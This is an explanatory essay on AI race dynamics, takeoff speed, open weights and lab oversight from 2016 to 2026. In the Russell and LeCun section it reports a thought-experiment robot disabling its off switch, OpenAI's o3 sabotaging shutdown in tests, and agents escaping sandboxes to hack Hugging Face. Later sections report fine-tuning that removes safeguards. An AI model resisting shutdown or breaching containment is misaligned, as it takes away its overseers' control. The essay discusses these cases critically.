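When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. It also adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = µ/(*en*). The table below shows the results for all three cases, with example percentages for *e* = 1 and µ = 2.

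| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster when µ is small | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capability | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − *n*µ/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − µ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | 42% | 67% |

If teams know nothing, the chance of disaster is zero when µ is at least *en*. If they know only their own capability, it is (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)µⁿ) when µ exceeds *en* − *e* + 1. If they know everything, the formula has an extra term, (µ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)µⁿ), when µ exceeds *e*.

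Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know everybody's capability than only their own. Adding teams usually increases the risk too. If teams know only their own capability, though, adding more can reduce the risk when skill matters a lot, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win.

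When real laboratories are ignorant, they don't behave quite like the teams in the model, who know the odds and reason correctly from them. OpenAI, for example, rushed ChatGPT out because of a false rumour.

In the model, publishing methods shrinks the lead, Δ, but a believable promise to share the benefits could reduce the enmity, *e*. The safety level is Δ/*e*, so halving both leaves safety unchanged. OpenAI's founders may have hoped to reduce enmity this way, since Brockman wanted to talk about humanity winning instead of any one company. There is little sign that it worked on their closest rival, as Hassabis responded to three weeks of talk about openness by calling it dangerous.

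The model also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, which is working out how to make an AI safe. In the model, a team that chooses complete safety gets it, and the only obstacle is the time it takes. If Yudkowsky was right that nobody knew how to build a safe AI, even a team with no rivals could cause a disaster. The model doesn't include misuse or a winner who becomes a tyrant either, because every AI that works counts as a success for the team that built it.

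### Did founding OpenAI speed up the race?

Some critics thought OpenAI's existence did more damage than its publications. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, a 2017 essay on the forum LessWrong, argued that DeepMind once had a comfortable enough lead to stop and check its work, but could no longer do so with a credible competitor close behind. According to the essay, OpenAI made DeepMind more dangerous than it would have been alone, and its published results made it easier for others to join the competition.

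The essay considered it more likely that neither laboratory was working on anything relevant to superintelligence. Its second argument was that OpenAI would then be drawing money and talent away from people working on the control problem. The charity Open Philanthropy had just made its largest grant ever, to OpenAI, in return for a board seat. The grant was bigger than its recent gifts to MIRI and three similar organisations combined. A reader who worked in machine learning replied that existing models struggled with simple language tasks, and that nobody at his company could imagine them suddenly becoming superintelligent. OpenAI's work turned out to be highly relevant to superintelligence, so the essay's charge about the race is the one that matters now.

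A good deal of evidence supports this. OpenAI's success with large language models ended DeepMind's lead, and the release of ChatGPT led Hassabis to talk of wartime. Former OpenAI staff started Anthropic and Musk started xAI, which gave DeepMind three new competitors instead of one.

Altman's defence, from his first email to Musk, was that somebody was going to build AGI anyway. Alexander had also heard in 2015 that competition was growing, and wondered whether OpenAI was "an act of desperation" by a Dr. Good who could see no other way to keep up. Facebook and Google already had large laboratories, and it is hard to believe that they would all have waited for DeepMind. But even if the race was bound to happen, OpenAI may have affected when it started, and a few more years would have given people more time to work on the control problem.

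If the charge is right that ChatGPT did more to speed up OpenAI's competitors than any paper OpenAI had published, the emails of January 2016 were partly about the wrong decision. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a product and kept the model's weights to itself, so becoming less open, as Sutskever proposed, would not have prevented that effect.

### Takeoff speed, 2016 to 2026

In Alexander's example of a hard takeoff, someone has a toy AI as clever as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis and begun to build a ring around the sun. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help in November 2026, almost eleven years after Alexander's essay and after a long series of steadily better models. The takeoff has been slow so far, but the control problem has not turned out to be easy, given what employees have said about the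 strongest models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Of the four cells in the table, the record looks most like a slow takeoff with a hard control problem, which Alexander said least about.

The best evidence that this could change comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. A small METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

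The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put growth in the index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. That might mean Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

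*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. These findings matter more for takeoff than the doubling does, because a hard takeoff requires AI to speed up the work of improving AI.

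At twice the old pace, developers make about two years' worth of progress in one year, which leaves time to test each model before the next. Alexander's example, ten years of progress in one month, would require about 120 times the old pace, or roughly six more doublings. People now disagree about whether those doublings will come, and how quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build better AIs without human help, less than a year away. He allowed that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could still hit a bottleneck. One year of faster growth on tasks with clear answers is not much to extrapolate from, but it is the first good measurement of the feedback that Yudkowsky and Alexander could only speculate about.

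People outside the laboratories have trouble following any of this. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that, apart from a single jump, the pace hadn't changed. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. Two weeks after the Anthropic study, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even the public models were getting harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

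Bostrom had hoped that laboratories could be open about capabilities while keeping their methods private. The Anthropic study attempted this, and it shows how hard it is to disclose one without the other. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The same worry lay behind Hassabis's email, and it may well be justified. But withholding the evidence is also convenient for a company with competitors, and outsiders have to take much of the best evidence about takeoff speed on trust.

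## Facebook's laboratory: ordinary engineering, done in the open

In January 2016 Hassabis and Sutskever both assumed that AI might one day be too dangerous to publish. Yann LeCun, who had led Facebook's laboratory since it opened in December 2013, thought people exaggerated the danger. He expected engineers to make AI safe as they had made aircraft safe, by building it, finding the faults and fixing them. He thought this would happen sooner if outsiders could see the work. He still thinks so, although the company gave away its best models and then stopped doing so.

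### Planes and Mars

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's founder, held the same view. In early 2016 he told the German newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* that machines serve people by default and would continue to "unless we really mess something up", as Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* reported. He compared people who worried about AI to someone in the 1800s worrying that planes might one day crash. He said people built planes first and dealt with flight safety afterwards, and that nobody would have built one if safety had come first. That February he told a trade fair that researchers were "nowhere near understanding how intelligence actually works", according to TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg on AI* (2016). That was true but a poor reason for calm, because researchers went on to build powerful AI without that understanding.

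*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes an exchange in which *The New York Times* asked Musk about these remarks. He replied that Microsoft's AI chatbot had just shown how quickly the technology could "turn incredibly negative". Users had taught the chatbot, Tay, to post racist abuse, but Microsoft took it offline within a day, so the episode fits Zuckerberg's view at least as well as Musk's. Clifford reported that Zuckerberg still called doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible" in a live video in 2017.

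Zuckerberg's comparison with planes leaves out much of how flying became safe. Each crash killed a limited number of people and left wreckage for investigators to study, and governments stopped airlines from flying designs that had not passed inspection. Laboratories could learn from AI accidents of that size in the same way, though the comparison supports government inspection as well as engineering. But Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared a first accident that would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

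Andrew Ng had led Google's deep-learning project and was now chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In March 2016 he told a San Francisco conference that "worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). A year earlier he had told Garling (2015), in *Google Brain’s Co-inventor Tells Why He’s Building Chinese Neural Networks*, that software was becoming more intelligent but that this didn't mean it was about to become sentient. He worried instead about jobs, such as those of America's 3.5 million truck drivers. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that a sentient machine might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that hype about evil AI was drawing attention away from the loss of jobs.

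Few of the founders had the fear Ng was answering. Bostrom's paperclip machine would need only a goal and the ability to pursue it to be dangerous, even if it had no feelings. Ng's comparison to overcrowding on Mars also works only if the danger is remote. By May 2026 Hassabis thought AGI could be four years away or less. He may be wrong, but a danger that might be four years away is worth preparing for now.

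### Horns, orangutans and coffee

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador gave a more careful argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They wrote that intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it to pursue a goal, but that it doesn't supply the goal or create a wish to dominate, any more than horns do. People connect intelligence with dominance, they argued, because humans evolved as primates who were often violent and for whom intelligence was key to social dominance. Orangutans are also intelligent, but they live mostly alone and the females don't seek dominance. Natural selection gave animals the instinct to survive, and AI has never gone through that process.

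LeCun and Zador took other dangers seriously, including AI weapons, unemployment and failures in systems that people's lives depend on. In their worst case, armies of superintelligent robots fight a third world war under human command. They feared that people would misuse AI, but thought the control problem was manageable.

Bostrom starts from the same premise, but thinks nearly any goal gives a machine reasons to stay switched on. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, made this objection on Facebook when LeCun posted the article there.

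Russell's example was a robot rewarded only for fetching coffee. Suppose a person will switch it off on the way with probability *p*, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the reward for the coffee is 1, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the person alone and 1 if it presses the button. The robot therefore presses the button however small *p* is, even though it has "no hatred, no desire for power" and no survival instinct.

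Zador replied that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. LeCun replied that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave out a safeguard. Both replies work in the example. If pressing the button reduces the robot's reward by *k*, whether through retaliation or a penalty its designers added, it presses only when *k* is less than *p*. Since *p* can't exceed 1, any loss greater than the value of the coffee is enough to stop the robot from pressing.

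The harder part is thinking of everything that needs a penalty. Zador himself suggested that a very powerful robot could put an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch instead of killing anyone. A penalty for harming people wouldn't cover that, and Russell answered that it was one of the things he was trying to prevent.

LeCun made three other arguments. First, the robot no longer has a reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. Second, engineers can add terms to its objective when it misbehaves, which is easier than reforming a person because they can alter the machine directly. Third, another AI built only to stop this one would win if it had similar computing power. The second argument matters most, but it assumes that the machine lets people change its objective. A robot with a reason to avoid being switched off has much the same reason to avoid being given a new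 objective.

LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped using clicks, and later time spent, to choose what to show people. Russell replied that Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which was what LeCun thought only a fool would do. LeCun found the story unremarkable because the company had noticed bad side effects and corrected them. The example supports both men, since it shows that capable engineers choose bad objectives and that they can replace them when the system can't prevent it.

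Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Bengio himself thought it was unclear whether people could solve it, but reasonable to hope they could.

Russell's own remedy was to stop giving machines fixed objectives and make them unsure what people want. He and three colleagues had worked out a simple case in 2016. Suppose a robot is considering an action whose value to people, *U*, it doesn't know. Acting at once is worth the average of *U*, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a person who will stop it only when *U* is negative, its average result is E[max(*U*, 0)], which is never worse than either. For example, if *U* has a 60 per cent chance of being 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being −5, acting at once is worth 4 on average and waiting is worth 6,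 so the robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The advantage disappears if the robot becomes certain about *U*, and it shrinks if the person makes mistakes.

### A planner with guardrails

LeCun wants to build safeguards into how the machine makes decisions. He explains the design in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview with a Google executive. The machine learns a "world model", which predicts the next state of the world from the current state and a possible action. To decide what to do, the machine searches for a series of actions that the model predicts will reach its objective. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun expects built-in guardrails to make such machines safe by construction.

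The machine chooses actions *a*₁ to *a*ₜ to minimise a cost *C*, which measures how far the final predicted state is from its objective. Every predicted state *s* must also satisfy *G*(*s*) ≤ 0 for each guardrail *G*. For example, a kitchen robot with a guardrail against swinging a knife near people would reject any plan that broke it, even if that plan would get dinner ready sooner.

Language models in their basic form, by contrast, produce one token after another without searching for a plan, and laboratories use examples and ratings to train them to give good answers. LeCun points out that there are infinitely many possible questions, so training can never cover them all. That is a good reason to distrust the models' safeguards, and LeCun considers these models intrinsically unsafe, according to French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*.

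His alternative has its own weakness, because a guardrail can check only what the world model predicts. LeCun wants the model to ignore details it can't predict, as a physicist describing a gas ignores the individual molecules. If the harm lies in one of those details, a dangerous plan will pass the guardrail. Somebody also has to define harm in terms the machine has learned for itself, which is the difficulty Yudkowsky raised about machines that learn happiness from smiles. A machine that searches for the actions that best achieve a fixed objective is also closer to Russell's coffee robot than a chatbot is, so its safety would depend even more on the guardrails.

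LeCun has conceded little since 2019. He never doubted that machines would one day match people in every field, and has said it might happen within five to ten years, though not through language models alone. In Seoul in October 2026, he still called an AI takeover science fiction. He said that progress would come gradually in many fields and that, with proper standards, AI would be safer than building jets (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, a South Korean news report). He acknowledged that in mathematics and software, AI now did more than reproduce what people already knew.

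LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that recent incidents with rogue AI didn't worry him. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. LeCun said the agents had done what people asked, and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed". He may be right about the cause, but his explanation weakens his 2019 argument that Russell's worry belonged to a fantasy world in which people were clever enough to build superintelligence and "ridiculously stupid" about safeguards. He now says that leading laboratories have built agents that can break into other companies and have been too careless to contain them.

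In 2019 LeCun could also say that hardly any AI acted on its own, so there was nothing to test. Palisade Research, a non-profit, ran a direct test in 2025, giving models a series of maths problems and warning them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. Russell would expect the first result, because an unfinished task was enough to make the model resist, without anyone giving it a survival instinct. The second result partly supports LeCun, since one sentence prevented most of the sabotage, but aircraft engineers would not accept a safeguard that failed 7 times in 100.

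Russell has since added a different argument. At a summit in New Delhi in November 2026, he said that AI trained on human behaviour was picking up the human survival instinct, according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct* (2026). If people in general threatened such a system, it would have a reason to act against them first. This answers LeCun and Zador even though natural selection never shaped AI, because AI learns to imitate the writing of people who were shaped by it.

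### From papers to Llama

LeCun defended openness on ordinary scientific grounds. He told Manyika that researchers who don't publish can fool themselves, and that he had seen ideas advance inside industrial laboratories because they looked amazing and nobody outside had checked them. He also argued that good scientists avoid employers that forbid them to discuss their work. Because a really hard problem needs the whole research community, he thought a small team working in secret could not produce AGI within a few years. He accepted that a laboratory might publish less for safety or geopolitical reasons, but said that "the more secretive you become, the more you slow yourself down".

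People who want AI to slow down won't mind that drawback. LeCun's point about errors is a better argument for openness, because outside researchers could find dangerous mistakes as well as scientific ones.

His other argument is about power. People will get much of their information through AI assistants, and every assistant has a bias, as every newspaper does. LeCun therefore wants many different assistants, built on open models by people in different countries. In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, an account of his talk at the VivaTech conference in Paris, he calls it arrogant to think that AI is safe only in the hands of a small group. He compares those who would block open models to the authorities who resisted the printing press.

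Facebook's laboratory published its papers and much of its code, including PyTorch, a program that researchers around the world use to build neural networks. In February 2023 the company, by then called Meta, went further and offered the weights of its language model Llama to approved researchers. Within about a week someone had put them online for anybody to download. Meta's leaders then debated every week whether to release the next version openly. LeCun and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, argued for release, though LeCun says he had no technical influence on Llama. Zuckerberg finally said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." Companies with more than 700 million monthly users still needed Meta's permission to use it.

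Two years later, in July 2025, Zuckerberg began to retreat from openness. He wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He had also set up a new group, TBD Lab, which LeCun says drew his researchers into short-term work on products. There was talk of restricting what they published, and LeCun left at the end of the year to found AMI Labs in Paris. LeCun gave this account while promoting AMI Labs, which is betting against language models. But Meta's change of policy is clear, and Chinese laboratories now release the best open models.

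LeCun wanted openness so that no company would decide for everybody. But Zuckerberg decided to release Llama and later to be more careful, and nobody outside Meta had a say in either decision. Bostrom had warned that a laboratory can reverse a policy of openness. Meta can't take back the Llama 2 weights that people have already downloaded, though, so the model will remain available whatever Meta does next.

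### What released weights have shown

In 2015, people at OpenAI hoped that many AIs of similar strength would restrain a bad one. Releasing a model's weights comes closer to that plan than anything OpenAI was doing at the time, because each user has a copy that no company can switch off.

The copies are close behind the best closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared benchmark scores in 2024 and found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. A year later, using a combined index of many tests, it put the average gap at about three months. Because the methods differ, the gap may have narrowed more slowly than these figures suggest. The comparisons also exclude anything the leading laboratories haven't released.

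Researchers can more easily measure how well a released model's safeguards last. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues put 330 harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2 and had another AI grade the replies. The model as Meta released it gave fully harmful answers to 0.3 per cent of the requests. After a little retraining meant to weaken the safeguards, the figure was about 80 per cent. Even retraining the released model on ordinary, harmless instructions raised it to 16 per cent, so a business could weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model for its customers.

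OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3.5 but let customers retrain the model through a paid service, which Qi and colleagues used to get similar results. OpenAI could at least screen those customers or close the service. Meta had no such control over copies on other people's computers. This lack of control also limits the benefit of having many people look for faults. When someone finds a flaw in open-source software, well-meaning users install the fix. A released model's makers can offer a safer version too, but an attacker will keep using the old one.

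Filtering training data can give longer-lasting protection. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed material about dangerous biology from a body of text and trained models on it from scratch. The models largely failed to learn the missing material even when retrained on as much as 300 million tokens of it, a result over ten times better than earlier defences had achieved. They lost none of their other abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, and filtering suits some dangers better than others. A model can do without facts about viruses, but one that writes good software will probably also be good at finding flaws in it.

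It is harder to show how much harm open models have done. In a 2023 exercise, 17 people used Llama 2, including a version without its safeguards, to seek help obtaining a pandemic virus, and some got nearly all the key information. The organisers had no comparison group using only a search engine, so nobody can tell how much the model helped. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues ran a better experiment in 2025, with 153 novices doing the kind of laboratory work needed to make a virus. Among those with leading chatbots and the internet, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. So few people finished that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and models have improved a great deal since.

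Scott Alexander criticised OpenAI's plan to be open in 2015, but in his 2026 essay *Open Questions On Open Weights* he explains why he is now neutral about open weights. He had assumed that AGI would be an algorithm that could leak, and that anyone who had it would match a leading laboratory. Improving a model now takes enormous computing power, so people who download one can use it but can't improve it much. He estimates that open models are about six months behind closed ones. If the closed models were safe, there would be six months to warn people and prepare defences. But he also thinks nobody yet knows how to align AI.

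Alexander worries more about misuse, but he expects AI to make bioterrorism twice as deadly before it makes it a thousand times as deadly. He thinks governments will panic and ban open weights after the first small disaster. He admits that there may be no small disaster first, because such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast. Even if there were one, a ban would stop the next release, but criminals would still have the model used in the attack.

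### The House report

By then American companies were using Chinese models heavily. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two committees, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of a seven-month investigation. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb's customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

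The report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee compares this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The chairmen say a model carries its makers' priorities into every product built on it, and that ordinary tests may not reveal how it differs from other models. If so, publishing a model's weights doesn't mean that anyone knows what is in them. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system would take six months.

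A company that uses open weights depends less on their developer than it would on Huawei or the maker of a closed American model. Airbnb runs its copies on servers in the United States, which the committees agree greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China, and Alibaba can't switch those copies off. China's leverage comes from controlling access to the next version. The chairmen note that new licences already require some large users to negotiate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered keeping its most advanced models within China.

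Their evidence on misuse is more worrying. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber-attacks by itself about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, the makers of Mythos Preview had judged it too dangerous for general release. The US standards agency NIST called Zhipu's model the most capable open model yet at such work. The chairmen say anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

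They conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cyber-security. A five-month gap is still close to six, and to Alexander's estimate, but a five-month-old model can now do more damage than before. The chairmen also say that Chinese developers have used fake accounts to collect answers from American models and train their own on them. If they keep up largely this way, American laboratories are helping to close the gap even while keeping their weights secret.

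Their example of actual harm comes from South Korea, where someone broke into several of the largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The banks could have used equally good AI to look for the same weaknesses first, so this counts against the hope that defenders would keep up. But this is only one series of attacks, and nobody has counted the attacks that defenders have stopped using open models.

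*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that none of the three companies the chairmen investigated responded immediately. Chinese experts had already dismissed the inquiry in August as an attempt to protect American dominance (Global Times, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026), but Global Times is a state newspaper defending its country's exports. The general case for open weights is stronger. More than a hundred companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI, signed an open letter supporting them in 2026. Supporters argue that criminals will get these models whatever the law says, so honest people should have them for defence.

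That argument works against an American ban, which would not stop Zhipu from publishing. It is a weaker reason to release a model more dangerous than any now available, because the release itself would give the criminals that model. Anthropic, which did not sign, says it supports open models that lack dangerous capabilities. LeCun accuses companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open source illegal, though Alexander found nobody who admitted to leading a campaign for a ban.

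The chairmen didn't ask for one either. They want a national effort to develop American models that companies can download and adapt, because they found no American model that matched the Chinese ones on price, performance and flexibility. Meta had been the obvious company to supply an American one.

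## DeepMind and Google: an outside board to oversee AGI

Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's three founders, thought no company should have as much freedom with powerful AI as Mark Zuckerberg had with Meta's AI. He believed such AI was safe only if the people who deployed it answered to someone besides their shareholders. He and his co-founders tried for about seven years to get Google to accept this, but failed.

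Before he worked on AI, Suleyman helped start a telephone counselling service for young Muslims and worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London. According to Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, he pushed harder than anyone else at DeepMind for an ethics and safety board. He worried mainly about what companies and governments would do with AI that worked.

Suleyman also rejected OpenAI's original plan to give AI to everyone. In a 2023 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, he said publishing future models would put "massively chaotic destabilising tools in the hands of absolutely everybody". But if only a few organisations should hold the strongest AI, somebody has to be able to overrule them.

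A hypothetical example shows why oversight by shareholders may not be enough. Suppose releasing a model would earn its owner 10 and cause an expected harm of 15, of which the owner would bear 3 in fines and lost customers. The owner would gain 7 from the release, while the world as a whole would lose 5. This could happen even if nobody in the company were malicious. An overseer who knew about all the harm and counted it would block the release.

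### The 2014 promise and the SpaceX meeting

DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the company, when Facebook was offering more money than Google, and they used it to ask for oversight. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported on the day the deal became public that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board. The founders also got Google to promise not to use their technology for weapons or surveillance.

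DeepMind and Google never announced who sat on the ethics board. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine from The Economist, that a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement would put any AGI that DeepMind created under the board's control. One of his sources said that all three DeepMind founders were members. If the report is right, Google made a serious concession. But AGI did not yet exist, and the two companies could later disagree about whether DeepMind had built it. DeepMind would not answer Hodson's detailed questions about the agreement.

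A safety board met in August 2015 at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. *The New York Times* described the meeting in 2023. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and its chairman, Eric Schmidt, attended, along with Musk, the investor Reid Hoffman and Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks of human extinction. Suleyman gave a talk called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He warned that AI would spread disinformation and destroy jobs, and that the public would blame Google. He said the company should share its wealth by helping to pay for a basic income. Musk agreed with him. Schmidt thought the fears were overblown, and Page expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed.

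The meeting ended without agreement. Sam Teller, then Musk's chief of staff, told Musk's biographer Walter Isaacson that Musk thought the council was "basically bullshit" and that Google's leaders did not intend to limit their own power. Musk was not a disinterested judge, because in June he had agreed to Altman's plan for a rival laboratory. He was helping to set it up while hearing DeepMind's confidential plans as a member of its safety board. Hassabis was furious when he found out.

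The board therefore had two weaknesses from the start. Google's most powerful people sat on it, so it could not easily overrule them, and at least one of the outsiders had interests of his own. People who understand AI well enough to oversee it often invest in it or want to build it. Excluding them makes a board more independent but may leave it with less expertise.

### Project Mario

Google announced the same month that it would become part of a new parent company, Alphabet, which would also own several smaller businesses. DeepMind's founders then tried to negotiate more independence within Alphabet. Mallaby gives the fullest account of these talks, code-named Project Mario.

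The founders wanted DeepMind to become a "global interest company", a new kind of company with a duty to the world as well as to its owner. Its board would have three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent members.

If the board decided by simple majority, a proposal would need five of the nine votes. When DeepMind and Alphabet disagreed, either side could win by persuading two of the three independent members, so Alphabet could lose a vote about a company it had bought. But the independent members could not change the outcome when DeepMind and Alphabet agreed. If both wanted to release a model, they would win by six votes to three even if every independent member objected.

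This could easily have happened after ChatGPT came out, when Alphabet badly needed a competing product. A board with this membership would probably have let DeepMind join the race. The independent members would have needed a majority or a veto to prevent that.

Mallaby also reports a plan to raise $5 billion from outside Alphabet, of which Hoffman pledged $1 billion. The money would have let the founders threaten to leave instead of relying only on moral appeals. But Alphabet owned DeepMind's existing technology and computers, so the founders could only have been sure of taking themselves and any colleagues willing to follow.

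The $5 billion was a large sum for the time, but it might not have lasted. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and the money would have covered about eight years of losses at that rate. But most of DeepMind's revenue came from Alphabet, and it would probably have lost that revenue by leaving. A leading laboratory can now spend more than $5 billion on computing in a single year. An independent DeepMind would soon have needed another owner, or a few donors with similar influence. Hoffman, who would have supplied a fifth of the money, was also an early donor to OpenAI.

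The talks ended in April 2021. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that Alphabet called them off. DeepMind's leaders had suggested several arrangements, including a partial spin-off and a legal structure that non-profit groups use. Instead, they got an ethics board, made up mostly of Google executives, to review DeepMind's work.

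*DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*, a 2023 forum post that collects press reports, quotes the founders' argument that powerful AI "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity". Google objected partly on financial grounds, replying that this made no sense after all it had spent on DeepMind. It had a point, since Alphabet had recently written off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it, and its directors would have had trouble explaining to shareholders why they were also giving up control.

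Changes in leadership also mattered. Page and Brin had bought DeepMind and took AGI seriously, but they gradually withdrew from running the company and handed Alphabet to Sundar Pichai in December 2019. Mallaby describes tension between Pichai and Hassabis from around 2017, when Pichai was more interested in near-term uses of AI in Google's products. Suleyman, the keenest advocate of outside oversight, moved from DeepMind to a policy job at Google at the end of 2019. Hassabis stayed, although he had failed to get what he wanted. He disliked raising money and valued the computing power Google gave him for research.

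Most of this account comes from DeepMind's side. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis and Suleyman at length, and both had reason to remember themselves as fighting for the public. But the press reports agree with him on the main facts, that the founders asked for independence and Google refused.

The refusal may have been predictable. As AI improved, DeepMind became more valuable, so Alphabet had more to lose by sharing control, and outsiders had more reason to want a say. An owner is most likely to accept an outside board while the technology looks unimportant, but a board accepted that early may exist only on paper, as the 2014 one did.

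In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, and it did not need approval from any outside body to do so. Hassabis, who had obtained a similar promise as a condition of DeepMind's sale in 2014, was one of the two executives who announced the change. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to protect national security.

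In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive and became its chair. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports directly to Pichai. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* that several engineers said they feared the barrier between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research. That autonomy would not give DeepMind the final decision on how Google uses the results.

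### Suleyman after DeepMind

In 2022 Suleyman tried again with a company of his own, Inflection AI, which he founded with Hoffman and Karén Simonyan. He made it a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated social purpose against profit. He told Axios in *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) that he and other founders had chosen this form to "experiment with incentivization structures, governance structures".

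This form of company lets directors put the public first, but shareholders still choose the directors. It also binds only the company. In March 2024 Microsoft, an ordinary corporation, hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's staff. Inflection kept its social purpose, but that purpose no longer covered the work of the people who had been building its AI.

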